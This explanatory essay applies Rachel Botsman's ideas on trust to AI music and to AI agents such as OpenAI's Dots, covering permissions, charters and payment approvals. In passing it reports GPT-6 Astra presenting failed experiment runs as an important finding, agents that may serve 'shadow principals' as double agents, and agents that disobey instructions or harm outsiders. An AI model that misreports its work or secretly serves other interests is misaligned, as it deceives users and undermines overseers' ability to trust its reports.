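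There are better data for music, both on how much AI-made content there is and on how much of it people choose. In June 2025, Deezer was receiving around 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 18 per cent of new uploads. VICE reported that by April 2026 the figure was nearly 75,000, or 44 per cent. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement from October, puts it at nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But VICE also reported that AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and that 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, most likely from bots. At those rates, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer.

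So a large supply of synthetic media need not mean that many people consume it. But Deezer tries to limit how much AI music its listeners hear. It labels AI tracks and has kept more than 42 million of them out of its recommendations, and by the end of 2026 it plans to let users exclude them from searches. The figures might look different on a service that did none of this. They also cover only the tracks that Deezer detects, and the company has an interest in showing that its detection tool works. Still, the example offers some hope for easing the fatigue that Botsman describes, because Deezer does much of the filtering for all its listeners, who don't have to investigate each song.

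The numbers of streams and Telegram followers don't measure belief. They make it less likely that synthetic media is persuading people on a huge scale, but they can't rule out a slower loss of confidence in everything people see. The argument that the threat is overstated is also mostly about politics. When Scientific American asked the forensics expert about the biggest current harms, the expert first named sexual images of people who had not consented to them, and listed disinformation after fraud. A fake sexual image can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Viewers can't prevent that by pausing or verifying, so the victim has to depend on laws against making such images and on platforms that take them down quickly.

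## Handing tasks to AI agents, and her advice to organizations

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent may not discover a mistake until the agent has sent the email or paid the bill, whereas a reader who doubts an article can choose not to act on it. Botsman deals with trust in AI agents most directly in her September 2024 article on the future of work, which is partly about fairness at work. She said on LinkedIn that she wrote it for Fast Company with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity.

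### Tools and decision-makers

Botsman compares three generations of her family. Her grandfather ran a clothes factory in London's East End and knew the details of his employees' family lives. She works with people across several time zones, many of whom she has never met. Her son, then almost 13, made virtual T-shirts in the online game Roblox and sold them for its currency.

She and her son also use AI differently. When she asks an AI to summarize a long research paper, it stays in the background or feels like something she controls. Her son lets AI tools make decisions and solve problems for him, and she has noticed that he often trusts them more than he trusts his teachers. She drew a similar contrast in her 2017 essay about Alexa and raised it again with journalists before a conference speech, according to TalentCulture's *Live from UNLEASH America*.

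The feeling of control can be misleading, though. Summarizing a paper means deciding what to leave out, and someone who hasn't read the paper can't see those decisions. Her son may have had more control than she suggests, since he presumably still had to carry out whatever the AI decided. Software can make a decision and leave a person to act on it, as when a chatbot tells a student which university to choose. It can also act without deciding much, as when a program reorders printer paper.

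Botsman uses the word "agents" even for her summarizing tool. The Institute for Security and Technology's *From Capability to Trust* (2026) describes a more independent kind of agent, software that works across several systems and can carry out multi-step tasks without human oversight. Such an agent may decide and act before anyone looks at the result.

Botsman seems to have said little in public about agents of this kind since 2024. She came closest in March 2025, when she gave TED the example of the fully autonomous car. In her undated interview with Thought Economics, she listed hiring a builder, hiring a babysitter and introducing a new AI tool as moments when people feel the unknown, but she didn't discuss agents. Her newsletter's headlines from June to August 2025 don't mention them either.

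Agents have since become ordinary consumer products. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". They were at first part of its $100-a-month plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December the company extended them to subscribers paying $20. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they can now also sign in to websites with a password manager.

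Botsman's question "to do what?" is harder to answer for an agent like Dots. A user can answer it for a specific task, such as booking a flight or summarizing a paper. But OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots will also "find ways to help before you ask", so the user has to decide how far to trust it with tasks that neither of them has identified yet.

### An agent that books a trip

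OpenAI says that Dots can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Travel is a useful test of Botsman's four traits of trustworthiness because the user can check only some of them. In an invented example, which isn't Botsman's, a woman in Chicago asks an agent to get her to her sister's wedding in Denver. She wants to arrive by Friday evening, stay two nights near the church and spend no more than $700. The agent chooses a flight and a hotel, then asks her to approve the payment.

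She can check much of its **competence**. She can see the dates, the airports, the total and the spelling of her name, and she can find out whether the price is reasonable with a few minutes of searching. It is harder for her to see what the agent left out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that United Airlines said in November it would block agents from booking tickets. United flies between Chicago and Denver, so the best flight may be one her agent couldn't buy.

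She needs more than one trip to judge its **reliability**. Ten good bookings would justify some confidence in the next one, but only if the system stays the same. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to different models to save computing power, so the model that books the eleventh trip may not be the one that booked the first ten. The traveller has to rely on the company to test such changes and tell her about the ones that matter.

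**Empathy**, in Botsman's sense, includes caring how your actions affect other people. Even if the agent feels nothing, the traveller can judge its results by checking whether it avoided the 5 a.m. flight she would hate and left enough time before the rehearsal dinner. She would learn much less from a sympathetic message about the stress of weddings. But to do this well, the agent needs to know a lot about her, perhaps from her calendar and email, and she can't inspect how the company handles that information.

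She can learn almost nothing about **integrity** from the itinerary. The agent could list a hotel first because it is next to the church or because it pays a commission, and the booking would look the same. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may also reflect. According to Constantin, OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, which removes one motive.

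The World Economic Forum's *Trust is the new currency in the AI agent economy* (2025) divides trust in AI into perceptions of competence and of intent, much as Botsman separates capability from character. In the travel example, the user can mostly check competence, but intent depends mostly on the company, and better habits on the user's part can't change that. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law journal article, proposes duties of care and loyalty for personal agents, and warns that without these duties the agents could become "double agents", Schneier's phrase for chatbots. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar instead propose "agent advocates" controlled by their users, which would require public access to capable models and computing power, common technical standards and market regulation.

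Botsman's traits also don't determine who pays for a mistake. Suppose the agent books the wrong weekend and the traveller approves it without noticing. OpenAI's payment system, ChatGPT Wallet, preserves a card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. But a valid ticket for the wrong weekend isn't defective, and Wallet's record would show that she approved it. She could lose the money even if she had judged the agent's competence sensibly.

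### Four recommendations to organizations

Botsman ended her 2024 article with four recommendations for organizations, in reply to "doomsayers" who expect AI to dehumanize trust and widen inequality. She thinks humanness and creativity will come to set people apart.

She first recommends training people at every level to verify information before trusting it, and making attribution part of company policy. A manager might require each report to state which parts AI produced and who checked them. This advice is sensible, but verification has become harder to teach. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

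Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give a good example in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of how AI did on the work of their own research group, Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on how much text the models it was evaluating could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. An employee who checked the runs would have confirmed that they had failed, but would have caught the mistake only by understanding experiments well enough to ask why.

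Training also does little good if the agent acts before the employee has checked anything. The manager therefore has to decide which actions a person must check before the agent takes them. Botsman doesn't discuss such permissions.

She also wants organizations to build people's "creative confidence" with AI. She says showing an idea will become easier than talking about it. For instance, a manager could let an accountant or a receptionist build a rough version of a new booking form instead of writing a memo. A survey of 37,500 people by the staffing firm Adecco offers some support for involving workers. Adecco Group's *Human connection builds trust for a responsible redesign of work* reports that workers who felt able to shape the future of their roles scored their trust in AI at 6.6 out of 10, against 3.3 for others. Adecco says that participation builds confidence, but people who already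 like AI may be keener to take part. A higher score also doesn't mean that the AI deserves more trust. An accountant building the booking form would still need to know whether an agent may use real customer records to test it.

The third recommendation is to choose which parts of an organization AI should drive and which should become more human. Botsman expects empathy, critical thinking and taste to become scarcer and more valuable. Epoch's experience supports her on taste. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. Her advice is harder to apply to empathy, because six months after the article she told TED that AI could take on some of the emotional work in medicine. A hospital manager who followed both pieces of advice would have to decide which kinds of empathy to keep for staff.

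She gives no rule for making such choices and doesn't say who is responsible for the parts that AI drives. The choices also need regular review. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Finally, Botsman asks organizations to rethink how teams come together, in person and online, because a trusting culture depends on rapport and shared experience. Managers would have to decide which meetings need everyone in a room and whether the timetable is fair to remote workers. She doesn't consider what happens when agents join these teams. According to Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026), agents may not follow instructions faithfully, or may spend time and resources on tasks that simpler systems could do. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings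 its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI's Dots agents will soon have their own email addresses, and people will be able to copy them into messages. Colleagues will need to know whose agent they are writing to and what it is allowed to agree to.

A short article from 2024 can't fairly be expected to include a policy for products that appeared two years later, but Botsman has since offered a principle that would help. Speaking to Thought Economics about how much leaders should reveal of their personal lives, she said that "trust needs clear expectations and clear limits". That is also good advice for managers who use agents, though they need a way to set the limits.

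### Deciding what an agent may do

In *Trusting AI*, on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin argues that trusting an AI's output is clearly useful when a task is recoverable or verifiable. A task is recoverable if the user can undo a mistake without much trouble or expense, and verifiable if the user can inspect the work before relying on it. Asking an AI to pick a good-value wine from a photographed list and explain its choice is both. Letting it invest an entire retirement portfolio without oversight does not qualify, because the owner may learn of an error too late.

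A manager could turn Godin's test into a set of permissions. An agent could act alone when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a refundable ticket. It would need approval for tasks such as emailing a client, because a person can check the email beforehand but can't take it back. If nobody could catch a mistake in time or undo it, the manager wouldn't give the agent the task. This is more practical than a general instruction to verify, because employees would also know when they don't need to check.

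Godin sees how such a system could decay when people watch an AI get tasks right, check it less often, and start giving it tasks that don't pass the test. Michael Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management tries to design around this habit. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage (2026) describes a chief financial officer who clears 17 recommendations from agents after midnight. If the officer changes only one, the acceptance rate is about 94 per cent. Schrage points out that this figure alone can't show whether the officer is an expert with a well-tuned agent or someone too tired to think.

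Schrage's remedy is an Agent Charter, a set of standing instructions about what an agent should do, what it should question and when it must seek permission. In one example, the officer has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent. At 11 p.m. the officer tells it to push one through anyway. The agent logs the conflict between the two instructions, without complying or refusing. For important decisions, Schrage wants the officer to have to say what has changed (an assumption, the measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off) rather than simply "confirm".

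Schrage also proposes "Reflective Escrow", in which the system holds some finished work until the person submits a revised prompt that reflects a changed understanding of the task. This resembles Botsman's trust pause, except that the tired officer doesn't have to remember to pause. He would reserve it for consequential conflicts, since endless deliberation would itself be a burden. He also grants that agents that simply do things "may be more mercy than menace".

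The charter is still a theoretical proposal. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Schrage is a fellow, mentions two findings by other researchers that fit it fairly well. Renee Gosline found that well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that it was most efficient to group tasks together, with human input at the start and end. Both findings suggest that a few well-chosen pauses could work better than constant supervision.

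A charter also depends on the agent following it, so limits that the agent can't override are safer. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint before the card network issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number. An agent that misread its instructions still couldn't complete a payment through Wallet without that approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before Dots act. These measures supply some of the permissions missing from Botsman's advice, although they give little protection to a user who approves purchases without reading them.

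Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely to AI agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would involve more trust, in Botsman's sense, than approving each purchase. A traveller who sets a $700 limit knows the most she can lose but not which hotel she will get.

People can also delegate without making a deliberate trust leap. OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for organizations with its Enterprise plan, so an employee may start using one because it is already there. Price and convenience matter too, and Schrage notes that launching agents is cheap while reviewing their work is not. Models' measured competence would justify delegating less of some office work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its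 employees on Epoch's own tasks. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a manager who relied only on such rankings could easily expect too much of an agent.

A better basis for delegating would be to try the agent on the organization's own tasks and count the time spent on corrections. Even if the trial succeeded, the manager would mostly learn about risks to the organization. Agents under test have also harmed outsiders, and a user's trust in an agent does nothing to protect them.
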